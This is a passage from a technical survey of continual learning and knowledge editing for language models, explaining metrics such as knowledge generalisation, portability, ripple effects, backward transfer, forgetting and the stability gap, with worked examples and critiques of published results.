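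That result is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark page that is kept updated, compares ten-game runs with two-game runs, scoring each run by the better of its last two games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives in the longer runs in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. The shorter runs also allow notes, so the comparison measures the value of extra practice rather than of memory as a whole. An outside audit in July concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but probably does not bring out models' best performance.

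### Whether gains from optimising an agent accumulate

Developers can also improve an agent by rewriting what surrounds its model, such as the prompts, tools and control code. Programs called agent optimisers automate this. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether a second round of optimisation builds on the first.

They took 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, and gave each optimiser the same agent, running GPT-5.5. Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 of the tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and on the other ten, which were new. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its own agent on all 22. The table gives the number of successful attempts, out of two per task, with the figures for the ten new tasks calculated by subtraction.

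| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, before round 2 | All 22, before round 2 | All 22, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |

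GEPA, which rewrites prompts, improved the agent on tasks it could practise but made it worse than the original on new ones. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, and most of the additions were lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness, which edits the control code, made general repairs that also worked well on new tasks, but its agent did worse in the second round. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. It was the only optimiser whose agent both beat the original on new tasks and improved again in the second round.

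Wang and colleagues credit this rule for the result, but the evidence is weak. They work at RELAI, the company behind the winning method. RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than its rivals could, and the study had no version without the rule for comparison. Some of the differences are also small. GEPA succeeded on only one fewer attempt than the original agent across all 22 tasks, and three fewer on the new tasks alone. Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, although RELAI-VCL had the higher combined score.

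Only the column for new tasks comes close to measuring success on arrival. The scores after round two come from tasks the optimisers had just used, so they cannot show whether the second round made the agents better at unfamiliar work. Measuring that would have required a third set of tasks reserved for testing.

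## Scoring generalisation to unseen questions

Most of the questions a service will receive are ones that nobody has corrected yet, so a good update should help with those too. Lin and colleagues measure this with a held-out set, H, whose questions come from the same sources as the stream but never appear in it:

KG(t) = Acc(f(t), H)

In the main experiment, plain fine-tuning raised knowledge generalisation from the frozen model's 31.25% to 48.91% by the end of the stream. The other update methods finished between 50.08% and 53.28%, below offline refining's 56.17%. All these figures are multiples of 1/1,280, so each probably comes from a single test of 1,280 questions, perhaps 256 from each of the five unfamiliar datasets. The margin of error on one score would then be about 2.7 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because every method answers the same questions,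 but elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method and the best of these update methods, got only six more questions right than the runner-up.

### How KG differs from the cumulative success rate

KG and CSR both use questions the model has not trained on, but they can move in opposite directions. In the plain fine-tuning runs, KG ended about three points above its average for the run, while CSR ended below its average because the familiar questions had run out. The mix of questions in H never changes, so a rise in KG must come from the model. H also seems to contain few or no familiar questions, since the frozen model scores 31% on it, close to its estimated 30% on unfamiliar questions.

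KG also tests only the current model, whereas CSR averages over every model since release. A bad update would therefore lower KG by the next morning, when CSR would have barely changed.

A fixed mixture can also be misleading if it doesn't match current traffic. Suppose H has equal shares of five sources, and an update raises accuracy on search queries by four points but lowers it by two on each of the others. KG falls by 0.8 points. But if search queries make up three quarters of the company's traffic, accuracy for its users rises by 2.5 points. The safest approach is to report accuracy on each source separately and then weight the results by current traffic.

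### Four distances from a correction

KG doesn't show how far any one correction carries. Suppose a user typed "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the service answered "Albert Einstein", and staff corrected this to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. An evaluator can then ask questions that are progressively further from the correction:

| Distance | Test question | What success suggests | What it leaves open |
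|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Which scientist was the first physics laureate? | The fix does not depend on exact wording | Whether the model can use the fact |
| Consequence | What did the first physics laureate discover? (X-rays) | The model can combine the fix with other knowledge | Whether it handles unrelated questions better |
| Same source | Another search query, on when April Fools' Day ends | The model is better at this kind of question | Which corrections helped |
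| New source or task | A question about a tenancy agreement | The improvement extends beyond the stream | Whether it will extend to the next new source |

At the last two distances, a single right answer means little because the frozen model, f0, might have given it too. The evaluator needs hundreds of questions and f0's score on them. The first two tests come from research on models that answer from memory, but the company's model would also need a passage with each question. For the second question, that passage would have to mention X-rays.

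### Rewordings

The generalisation rate in model editing is usually this:

generalisation rate = (rewordings of corrected questions that the edited model answers correctly) ÷ (all rewordings tested)

A method can fix nearly every error and still score close to zero for generalisation. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B. GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability but 0.05 for generalisation, because a reworded question rarely landed close enough to the stored one to trigger the correction. HoReN, their own codebook method, scored 0.99 and 0.93. It compares the internal representations of the new and stored questions by direction only, not length, which raised generalisation from 0.07 to 0.33 in a separate test. It also nudges each new question towards the stored entries it most resembles, which accounted for the rest of the gain.

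The scoring method matters as much for generalisation as for error fixing. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Llama, AlphaEdit's generalisation score on ZsRE fell from 82.0% under teacher forcing to 45.1% under free generation.

Rewordings can be easy or hard. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of about 506,000 questions based on real changes to the Wikidata database. A language model rewrites each question both plainly and in the style of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. The company's own logs are a better source of rewordings, because users have already asked the same thing in many ways.

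### Consequences of a corrected fact

Researchers call the next score portability:

portability = (correct answers to questions that depend on a corrected fact) ÷ (all such questions)

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested several distances on the same edits. Their FictBio dataset contains realistic changes, such as a company appointing a new chief executive, but the new people are fictional, so the model cannot already know about them. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first.

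| Training method | Rewordings | Multi-step questions | Questions needing two or three new facts | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 88.4 |
| Imitation, direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| Imitation, multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 90.4 |

AlphaEdit answered 96.5% of the original questions correctly, so it had stored the facts even though it scored only 4.3% on multi-step questions. In the two imitation methods, a copy of the model reads a short story about the change and answers questions, and the model being trained learns to give the same answers without the story. The last method, Gao and colleagues' own, trains on questions that use the new fact as an intermediate step. It scored about the same (94.1%) on question forms it had not trained on,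 so it had learned more than the templates.

Allowing the model to reason before answering widened the gap. AlphaEdit fell from 96.5% to 17.5% on the original questions, while the last method rose from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions needing several new facts. All the scores on the multi-fact questions are multiples of 1/96, which suggests 32 questions and three runs, so they are less precise than they look.

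Results are much worse after long series of edits. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Llama with MQuAKE, GLIME scored 80.0% on reworded questions but only 18.4% on multi-step questions, where AlphaEdit scored 7.9%. GRACE, which barely changed the model's answers, scored 6.0% on the multi-step questions, so most of AlphaEdit's score is probably what an unedited model would get. GLIME's other portability score, 63.3% on multiple-choice questions, is better treated as a rewording score because those questions ask about the edited fact itself.

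False edits make portability harder to interpret. On MQuAKE's deliberately false facts, the score of Gao and colleagues' method fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned first. In one case the model recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional", and went back to the old one. That is arguably sensible, and the model may be less likely to reject true corrections.

A wrong answer to a multi-step question can also mean that the model never learned the other fact. Gao and colleagues therefore removed MQuAKE questions that the unedited model could not answer using the old fact. WikiBigEdit builds its multi-step questions from pairs of facts that are both in its updates. For example, the podcast was named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so the question is who makes the product the podcast was named after.

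The original fix may also have failed, but dropping failed fixes would make the samples unequal again. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores related facts only for edits that worked, so each version of an editor is scored on its own set. Two versions had identical scores on one type of related fact for the few edits that worked with both. An evaluator should report portability over all corrections first, then over the corrections that every method fixed.

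### The same source and new sources

KG covers the third distance. If corrections to search queries improve accuracy on other search queries, the model has probably learned something general, such as how to interpret a fragment without punctuation. Asawa and colleagues' gain measure serves a similar purpose for agents.

For the fourth distance, let N be a set of questions from a source that is in neither the upstream data nor the stream. The score is the change from the frozen model:

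change on a new source = Acc(f(t), N) − Acc(f0, N)

A positive result counts as generalisation and a negative one as forgetting. Work on task sequences calls the related effect on future tasks forward transfer. Jung and colleagues' edits produced both generalisation and forgetting. Llama's score on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, rose from 50.3% to 59.6% with GLIME and to 65.4% with AlphaEdit. Its score for following instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6% with GLIME and to 48.1% with AlphaEdit. The SQuAD gain may not mean better reading, because a long series of short factual edits could have taught the model to answer briefly.

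*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier experience. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks. But an agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of levels and finish 24% of tasks. Without a baseline, these scores therefore can't show whether experience helped.

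### Fixes that spread too far

After the Nobel correction, the model might over-generalise and also answer "Röntgen" when someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in chemistry, which went to Jacobus van 't Hoff. Reworded versions of the corrected question cannot detect this error, because a model that answered "Röntgen" to every question about the Nobel Prize would pass.

Many locality tests would also miss it, because their questions are too far removed from the edit. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the edit is about the leader of Mexico and the locality question is about the capital of France. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that most editing methods performed much like the unedited model on locality questions drawn from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but differed more clearly on questions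 written to test locality.

A near-neighbour test uses questions that closely resemble the corrected one but have a different answer. WikiBigEdit pairs each update with a fact that has a similar subject and relation. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.74 on ZsRE, where the locality questions are unrelated to the edits, and 0.19 on WikiBigEdit. HoReN's was 0.99 on ZsRE and 0.65 on WikiBigEdit. Fang and colleagues attribute part of HoReN's drop to WikiBigEdit's more complicated wording, so the similarity of the questions may not explain all of it.

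A codebook method illustrates the conflict with generalisation. The chemistry question shares more words with the original than the rewording "Which scientist was the first physics laureate?" does, so a matching rule loose enough to accept the rewording may also accept the chemistry question.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, score both effects for each edit:

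- positive ripple rate = (related facts that should change and do) ÷ (related facts that should change)
- negative ripple rate = (facts that should stay the same but go from right to wrong) ÷ (facts that should stay the same)

Across five editors on GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, the rates averaged 62.5% and 64.7%, so the editors broke neighbouring facts about as often as they updated the ones that should have changed. In a larger comparison on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made 99.2% of the requested edits but scored between 43% and 63% on three kinds of consequence. Even those scores may be too high, because each editor in this comparison also edited some related facts directly.

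The negative rate counts every broken neighbour, whatever the new answer is. The company can separate over-generalisation from ordinary forgetting by counting how many broken answers repeat the correction. If the model now answers "Röntgen" for the chemistry prize, the fix has spread, while "Marie Curie" suggests some other damage.

Most, but not all, of the test questions should be close to the correction. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied eight methods for removing knowledge from a model and found that unintended losses were largest near the target and faded with distance. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can also disturb facts far beyond the one or two steps that benchmarks usually check. A small random sample of old questions would cover some of these distant facts.

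### Testing after a few examples

All the tests above give the model no chance to prepare. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlooks part of what a model has retained. People often need a reminder to recall old knowledge, and they relearn it faster than they first learned it. If a model also recovers after a few examples, its knowledge was hard to reach rather than lost.

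One study trained image classifiers on five sequences of 5 to 20 tasks, made from handwritten digits and small photographs, and saved a checkpoint after each task. It then tested every checkpoint on every task, past and future. Before each test, it trained a copy of the checkpoint for ten steps on k examples of the task, where k was 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. A 20-task sequence needs 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests per method.

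Plain fine-tuning was often close to chance on old tasks and far behind replay when given no examples, but it nearly matched replay when given five. The same few examples helped much less on tasks the model had never learned, which is good evidence that it was relearning the old ones. On future tasks, elastic weight consolidation became worse at learning new material over the course of the longer sequences. The usual measure of plasticity, accuracy right after full training on a task, had shown almost no difference between methods.

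Inamdar and colleagues also measure how quickly a model adapts, using a score called SAUCE:

SAUCE = (average error over the range of k − lowest error) ÷ (highest error − lowest error)

Lower is better. If error falls steadily from 80% to 20% over ten examples, the score is 0.5. If the whole improvement comes from the first example, it is 0.05. (The printed formula subtracts the lowest error once from the total area under the curve, which can give values above 1. The version here follows the paper's description.)

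By this score, replay methods adapted more slowly than plain fine-tuning. This result is less certain than the one about relearning, because the methods did not always use the same learning rate in the training steps before each test. On one 20-task sequence, the rate was 0.2 for plain fine-tuning, 0.1 for ordinary replay and 0.03 for DER++, another replay method. The rescaling also removes the absolute level of accuracy, so a replay model that already does well on old tasks is scored only on the small improvement that remains.

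Inamdar and colleagues suggest that a developer could sometimes skip replay and give the model a few examples when an old task returns. That would not suit a question-answering service very well, since users don't supply solved examples before asking. But ease of relearning still matters to the company. If quiz questions return after three months, staff will have a few corrections by the first evening, so a test with five examples would estimate how well the service will do the next day. The result should be compared with that of f0 after the same five examples. The published evidence covers only image classification, so the company would have to test whether its language model recovers as easily.

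### How a held-out set fails

The most obvious problem is overlap between H and the stream. Setting H aside first and dividing the data by passage prevents much of this, but real logs also contain rewordings of the same question. If a tenth of H repeats corrected questions and the model gets 90% of those right, a model that scores 50% on the unseen questions will score 54% overall. Staff should search for questions with similar meanings as well as identical text.

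The model may also have read the held-out questions, with their answers, during pretraining. The MRQA datasets have been public since 2019 or earlier, so a current model could score well on them before any update. Subtracting the frozen model's KG removes only some of this advantage, because an update may just teach the answer format that lets the model produce what it had already memorised. One solution is to ask about fictional people, as in FictBio. Another is to ask about recent facts, but the questions need to be replaced as new models are trained. WikiBigEdit's first version covers changes from February to July 2024, which newer models have probably read about, but its automatic pipeline can produce later questions. The company can also draw on recent private logs.

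Finally, H loses its value if developers use it to make choices. KG is a quarter of the overall score that Lin and colleagues used to choose each method's settings. They do not describe a separate held-out set for this, so the same questions may have been used both to choose the settings and to grade them. If a company compared 20 equally good versions on 1,280 questions, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.6 points better than it was, assuming the versions' errors were independent. In practice the bias would be smaller, because the versions would agree on most questions. Checking H every morning before accepting an update creates the same bias more slowly. The company can keep a second held-out set that it uses only a few times a year, and replace H with fresh questions whenever scores on the two sets start to diverge.

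## How these scores relate to standard accuracy, forgetting and transfer measures

Most papers on continual learning report average accuracy, forgetting and transfer instead of the five scores described so far. Almost all of the measures in both sets summarise the same table of test results, so a company that keeps this table for its own stream can calculate both sets and judge how far a published result applies to it.

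### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out this table, the accuracy matrix, for sequences of tasks. Each time the model finished learning a task, they tested it on every task, including those it had not reached yet. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, so each row describes one version of the model and each column follows one task over time. For T tasks, they defined three measures:

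- **Average accuracy** = the mean of R(T,i) for i = 1 to T
- **Backward transfer** = the mean of R(T,i) − R(i,i) for i = 1 to T−1
- **Forward transfer** = the mean of R(i−1,i) − b(i) for i = 2 to T

Here b(i) is the accuracy on task i of a network with random, untrained weights. Backward transfer compares the final model's accuracy on each task with the model's accuracy just after it learned that task, so a negative value means forgetting. However, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, use "backward transfer" only for improvements on earlier tasks.

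The table also fits an update stream if each episode counts as a task and the upstream model has its own row, numbered 0. Suppose the company runs three episodes of equal size and gets these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| f1 | 90 | 38 | 36 |
| f2 | 80 | 92 | 45 |
| f3 | 78 | 84 | 91 |

### From the matrix to the scores

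When the questions arrive, f0 answers the first episode, f1 the second and f2 the third. The cumulative success rate is therefore the average of the entries R(i−1,i), which is (40 + 38 + 45)/3 = 41%.

Online knowledge retention is the average of the last row excluding the newest episode, (78 + 84)/2 = 81%. Average accuracy also includes the newest episode, so it is higher, at 84.3%.

Accuracy on episode 1 fell from 90% just after its update to 78% at the end, and accuracy on episode 2 fell from 92% to 84%. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −10 percentage points. It also equals final online retention (81%) minus the average accuracy on each of these episodes just after its own update (91%).

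An untrained network is a poor baseline for forward transfer because it would get almost every question wrong. Forward transfer would then be about 41.5 points here, mostly from the upstream training. The frozen model, f0, is a fairer baseline. When each episode arrived, f1 scored 8 points higher than f0 on episode 2, and f2 scored 10 points higher than f0 on episode 3, so forward transfer averages +9 points.

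With this baseline, forward transfer is almost the same thing as the lead over the frozen model:

CSR − frozen model's CSR = forward transfer × (T−1)/T

The frozen model's success rate is 35%, so the lead is 6 points, which is two thirds of the forward transfer of 9. The lead is smaller because f0 answers the first episode in both runs, so neither run can be ahead on that episode. Over 100 episodes the difference is negligible. In Lin and colleagues' streams, plain fine-tuning finished 18.0 points ahead of the frozen model, which implies forward transfer of about 18.2.

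The error-fixing rate does not follow from the matrix, because it concerns only the part of an episode that the model got wrong. If k is the share of correct answers that survive the update, then:

R(i,i) = R(i−1,i) × k + (1 − R(i−1,i)) × EFR(i)

For episode 1, this gives 0.90 = 0.40k + 0.60 × EFR. If the update kept every correct answer, it fixed 83% of the errors. If it fixed every error, it kept 75% of the correct answers.

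The protocol of Lin and colleagues has the opposite gap. Right after each update, it re-asks only the queries the model had got wrong, so it never measures R(i,i), and backward transfer can only be bounded. Plain fine-tuning left about 80 of its 6,400 queries unfixed, so its accuracy right after each update averaged at most 98.75%. Its final online retention was 77.7%, so backward transfer was no worse than about −21 points. Re-asking the whole episode after each update would give the exact figure.

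Upstream retention and knowledge generalisation each need an extra column, one for the upstream data and one for the held-out set.

A full matrix for 100 episodes of 64 questions takes about 646,000 answers. The standard measures above need only about 25,000, because they use just the first and last rows, the diagonal R(i,i), and the first attempts R(i−1,i).

### Where the correspondence breaks down

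Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested each task on images the model had not trained on. The company's matrix reuses each episode's own questions, and the model was trained on the ones it got wrong. Much of the 90% for episode 1 may therefore be memorisation, and the later fall to 78% may be a loss of memorised answers. Published figures for backward transfer come closer to measuring the loss of a skill.

Unlike tasks, the sources in Lin and colleagues' streams have no clear boundaries, and they recur. If episode 3 contains quiz trivia, training on it may refresh what the model learned from the trivia in episode 1. R(3,1) would then reflect both forgetting and later practice, and the same update method would appear to forget less on a stream whose sources recur often.

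The company can avoid both problems by giving each source its own column of held-out questions and adding a row of scores after every update. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato similarly suggested using more rows than tasks to plot how accuracy on each task changes during learning. However, the model never finishes learning a source, so backward transfer has no obvious baseline. An evaluator can instead measure how far each source's score has fallen from its earlier best.

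### Forgetting from the peak

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting this way:

forgetting of task j after update k = (highest R(l,j) for any l < k) − R(k,j)

They then average it over the earlier tasks. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks starts at 0.7 and becomes 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns the other three. Forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2 because it is measured from the initial 0.7. In the company's matrix, both earlier episodes score highest right after their own updates, so forgetting is 10 points, the same size as backward transfer.

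*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that forgetting measured from peak accuracy can never be smaller than backward transfer with its sign reversed, because the peak is always at least as high as the accuracy right after learning. The two measures are equal when accuracy on each task never rises after the model has learned it.

The difference can be large in practice. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, updated a model of brain scans on four groups of patients in turn and measured how well it still reconstructed scans from the earlier groups. In one configuration, forgetting was 0.87 decibels but backward transfer was only −0.14, so a reader who saw only backward transfer would think the model had lost almost nothing. One possible reason for the gap is that quality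 on some groups rose after later training before it fell. Another is that the paper's forgetting score cannot go below zero, so a gain on one group offsets a loss on another in backward transfer but not in forgetting.

However, random variation biases the peak upwards, and the bias grows with the number of tests. Suppose accuracy on an old source is constant, but measurements of it vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of 100 independent measurements will be about five points above the true value on average, so the company would report about five points of forgetting that never happened. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias, because it compares two fixed points in time. A company that tests every night should therefore smooth its scores before looking for the peak.

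### Learners with little to forget

A model that never learned much has an advantage on both measures. Smith and colleagues tested Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in a network's outputs, on handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time. Its forgetting was 0.0, but its final accuracy was only 24.2% because it hardly learned the new digits. A replay method had forgetting of 6.4 points and a final accuracy of 93.5%.

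Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes it was −40, although average accuracy after all 20 tasks fell only from 53% to 43%. These figures imply that average accuracy right after learning each task rose from about 61% to 81%. The network trained for longer therefore had more accuracy to lose, but it also lost a larger share of it, about half compared with an eighth. Extra training did make forgetting worse, but by less than the backward transfer figures suggest.

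Dividing the drop by what the model had to lose makes this adjustment. There are two useful versions:

- **Share of peak lost** = (peak − current accuracy) ÷ peak
- **Share of gain lost** = (peak − current accuracy) ÷ (peak − frozen model's accuracy)

The table applies both to the company's matrix and to an invented weak learner that raises accuracy on episode 1 by only two points.

| Case | Frozen | Peak | Final | Drop in points | Share of peak lost | Share of gain lost |
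|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, episode 1 | 40 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 13% | 24% |
| Company, episode 2 | 30 | 92 | 84 | 8 | 9% | 13% |
| Weak learner, episode 1 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 100% |

The weak learner has the smallest drop but has lost everything it gained from the update. It looks bad only in the column for share of gain lost. But that ratio is unreliable when the gain is small. On 64 questions, a gain of two percentage points is about one answer, which may be lost by chance. As with retain rates, the company should report the accuracies next to the ratio.

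Chaudhry and colleagues measure the failure to learn separately, and call it intransigence:

intransigence on task k = a*(k) − R(k,k)

Here a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on all k tasks together. Negative intransigence means learning the tasks in order worked better than learning them together. If the reference model scored 95% on the company's third episode, intransigence would be 95 − 91 = 4 points.

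For the company, the reference could be a model refined offline on all the corrections so far. Held-out questions would give a better comparison, since both models have trained on the corrections. In Lin and colleagues' study, offline refining's lead in knowledge generalisation is close to such a measure, although their held-out set covers every unfamiliar source rather than only the latest material.

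### The stability gap

All the measures above test the model between updates. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) also tested image classifiers during training, after every step, on 1,000 images from each task. Most of the experiments used replay. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply and then partly or fully recovered, usually before researchers would normally test. The paper calls this temporary loss the stability gap.

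They proposed two main scores for it:

- **Minimum accuracy** is the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time since the model learned it, averaged over those tasks.
- **Worst-case accuracy** = (1/k) × (accuracy on the current task k) + (1 − 1/k) × (minimum accuracy).

Suppose that during the company's third update, accuracy dips to 55% on episode 1 and 60% on episode 2 before reaching the 78% and 84% in the matrix. Minimum accuracy is then 57.5% and worst-case accuracy is 68.7%, both well below the average accuracy of 84.3%.

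The dips can be very brief. On Split MNIST, minimum accuracy was 73.0% when measured after every step, 77.4% every ten steps, and 91.3% every hundred. On a harder benchmark, with 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9% but minimum accuracy was 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps still gave a minimum of 3.6%, so some of those low scores may have lasted longer.

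The gap grew when consecutive tasks were less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three sets of digits, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between sets from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

A third score, windowed forgetting, is the largest fall in accuracy within any w consecutive tests. When the network saw each Split MNIST image only once, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten steps, while ordinary forgetting was 5 points. The paper cites Chaudhry and colleagues for ordinary forgetting but measures it from the accuracy right after learning, which makes it backward transfer with the sign reversed. Windowed forgetting needs no task boundaries, so it suits the company's stream. With one test per night and w = 2, it gives the largest drop from one night to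 the next.

De Lange and colleagues explain the dip by treating each training step as the sum of two pulls on the parameters, one towards learning the new task and one towards preserving the old ones. At the end of a task the model already fits its stored examples, so replaying them exerts almost no pull. At first, therefore, the new task moves the parameters almost unopposed. Once the model starts getting the stored examples wrong, replay pulls harder and the model relearns them. Regularisation has a similar weakness, because the penalty is zero until the parameters have moved.

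This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM, adjusts any step that would increase the error on stored examples, so it should reduce the dip. But on Split MNIST, its dip was larger than ordinary replay's.

Later work found that more replay does not remove the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when the network trains on all the data from every task so far. *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, 2024) found the gap even when the tasks were all of the same kind. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that further training of language models on medical text lowered their scores on medical tasks for the first 5 billion tokens, after which the scores recovered and improved.

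*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) extended the finding to agents that learn from rewards. The agents balanced a pole in three tasks with the same physics but differently scrambled sensor readings. They kept practising every earlier task in equal shares, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps early in each task. For each of the four learning algorithms, average performance over 50 runs dropped sharply after at least one change of task.

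Pusch and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay on a straight line between those before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, these intermediate models did about as well on the first task as the models at either end. Ordinary training could therefore have reached the new weights without a large dip in performance on that task, but it took a different path. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually increases how much new examples count in training, starting from zero, and reports a much smaller dip than with an abrupt switch.

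If the company trains a copy of its model overnight and replaces the live one only when training is finished, users never experience the dip. But an update on 30 errors may take only a few dozen steps, so training could end before the model has recovered. Training on errors alone also gives the model no old examples to relearn from. The company could test copies trained for different numbers of steps to see whether old answers improve again with a little more training and replay.

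### Forgetting or confusion

Accuracy on old material can fall even when the model has retained that material. *New Metrics for Disambiguating Feature Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Melton, Brito da Silva and Wunsch, 2026) describes one cause of this, overshadowing, in which the model assigns examples of an old class to a new class with overlapping features. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores all its training examples and so cannot forget them, but its accuracy on an old class can still fall when similar examples from a new class arrive.

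Melton and colleagues' Overshadowing and Forgetting Index combines the drop in accuracy on each class with a measure of how much the classes overlap, and gives the proportions of the drop due to overshadowing and to forgetting. They tested it on a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, using images of digits and everyday objects, either shuffled or presented one class at a time. The index correctly attributed no forgetting to the nearest-neighbour classifier. When the object images were presented one class at a time, overshadowing grew as that classifier's accuracy fell. For the neural network, forgetting increased with each new class, with brief spikes of overshadowing.

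The nearest-neighbour result is a good check on one extreme. The neural network has no such check because nobody knows its true split, so its proportions are harder to trust. The conference abstract also gives no formula for the index.

A more direct test is to limit the model's choices. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026), a network trained with elastic weight consolidation learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. When it could choose from all ten digits, it put 98.7% of the old digits in the new classes. When it could choose only from the old digits, it got 84.4% of them right. The network could still tell the old digits apart, but it gave the new classes higher scores.

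For the question-answering company, the nearest equivalent is a correction that also changes the answer to another question, such as "Röntgen" replacing the right answer about the first chemistry prize. Staff could offer the model both names and see which it picks, or add a hint to the question. If the model easily recovers the old answer, a few examples that contrast the two questions may work better than replaying a large sample of old data.

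Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer was to being right. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two classifiers that both get the same image wrong. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and its chosen class 0.49, while the other gives them 0.05 and 0.70. If this pattern held throughout a test, the two models would have identical accuracy matrices, although the first came much closer to retaining the correct answers.

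Anwar and colleagues propose six scores between 0 and 1 that capture such differences. The confusion margin, for example, is 1 plus the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability the model gives any class. It is 0.99 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. Other scores use the rank of the correct class or its probability alone.

They also used these scores to choose what to replay, favouring classes whose scores were falling. On 100 classes of small photographs, a rank-based score raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7% and cut forgetting from 53.2 to 44.5 points. But using the ordinary training loss instead worked about as well, with 41.4% accuracy and 43.7 points of forgetting. The company could therefore get most of the benefit by recording the model's loss on a sample of old correct answers each night, which may give warning before the answers change.

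## How the goals trade off in experiments

A neural network stores what it knows in shared parameters, so training it on one question also changes its answers to others. For small updates, calculus gives a good estimate of the effect. An example's loss measures how wrong the model is on it, and its gradient lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on a new example moves the parameters against its gradient, which changes the loss on an old example by roughly:

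change in old loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (new gradient · old gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the correction also helps the old question. If it is negative, the correction harms it, and a higher learning rate speeds up both the learning and the harm. If the two questions depend on entirely separate parameters, the sum is zero and the correction doesn't change the old answer.

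### How each kind of method protects old answers

Training with regularisation minimises:

(loss on the errors) + λ × Σ w(i) × (new value of parameter i − old value)²

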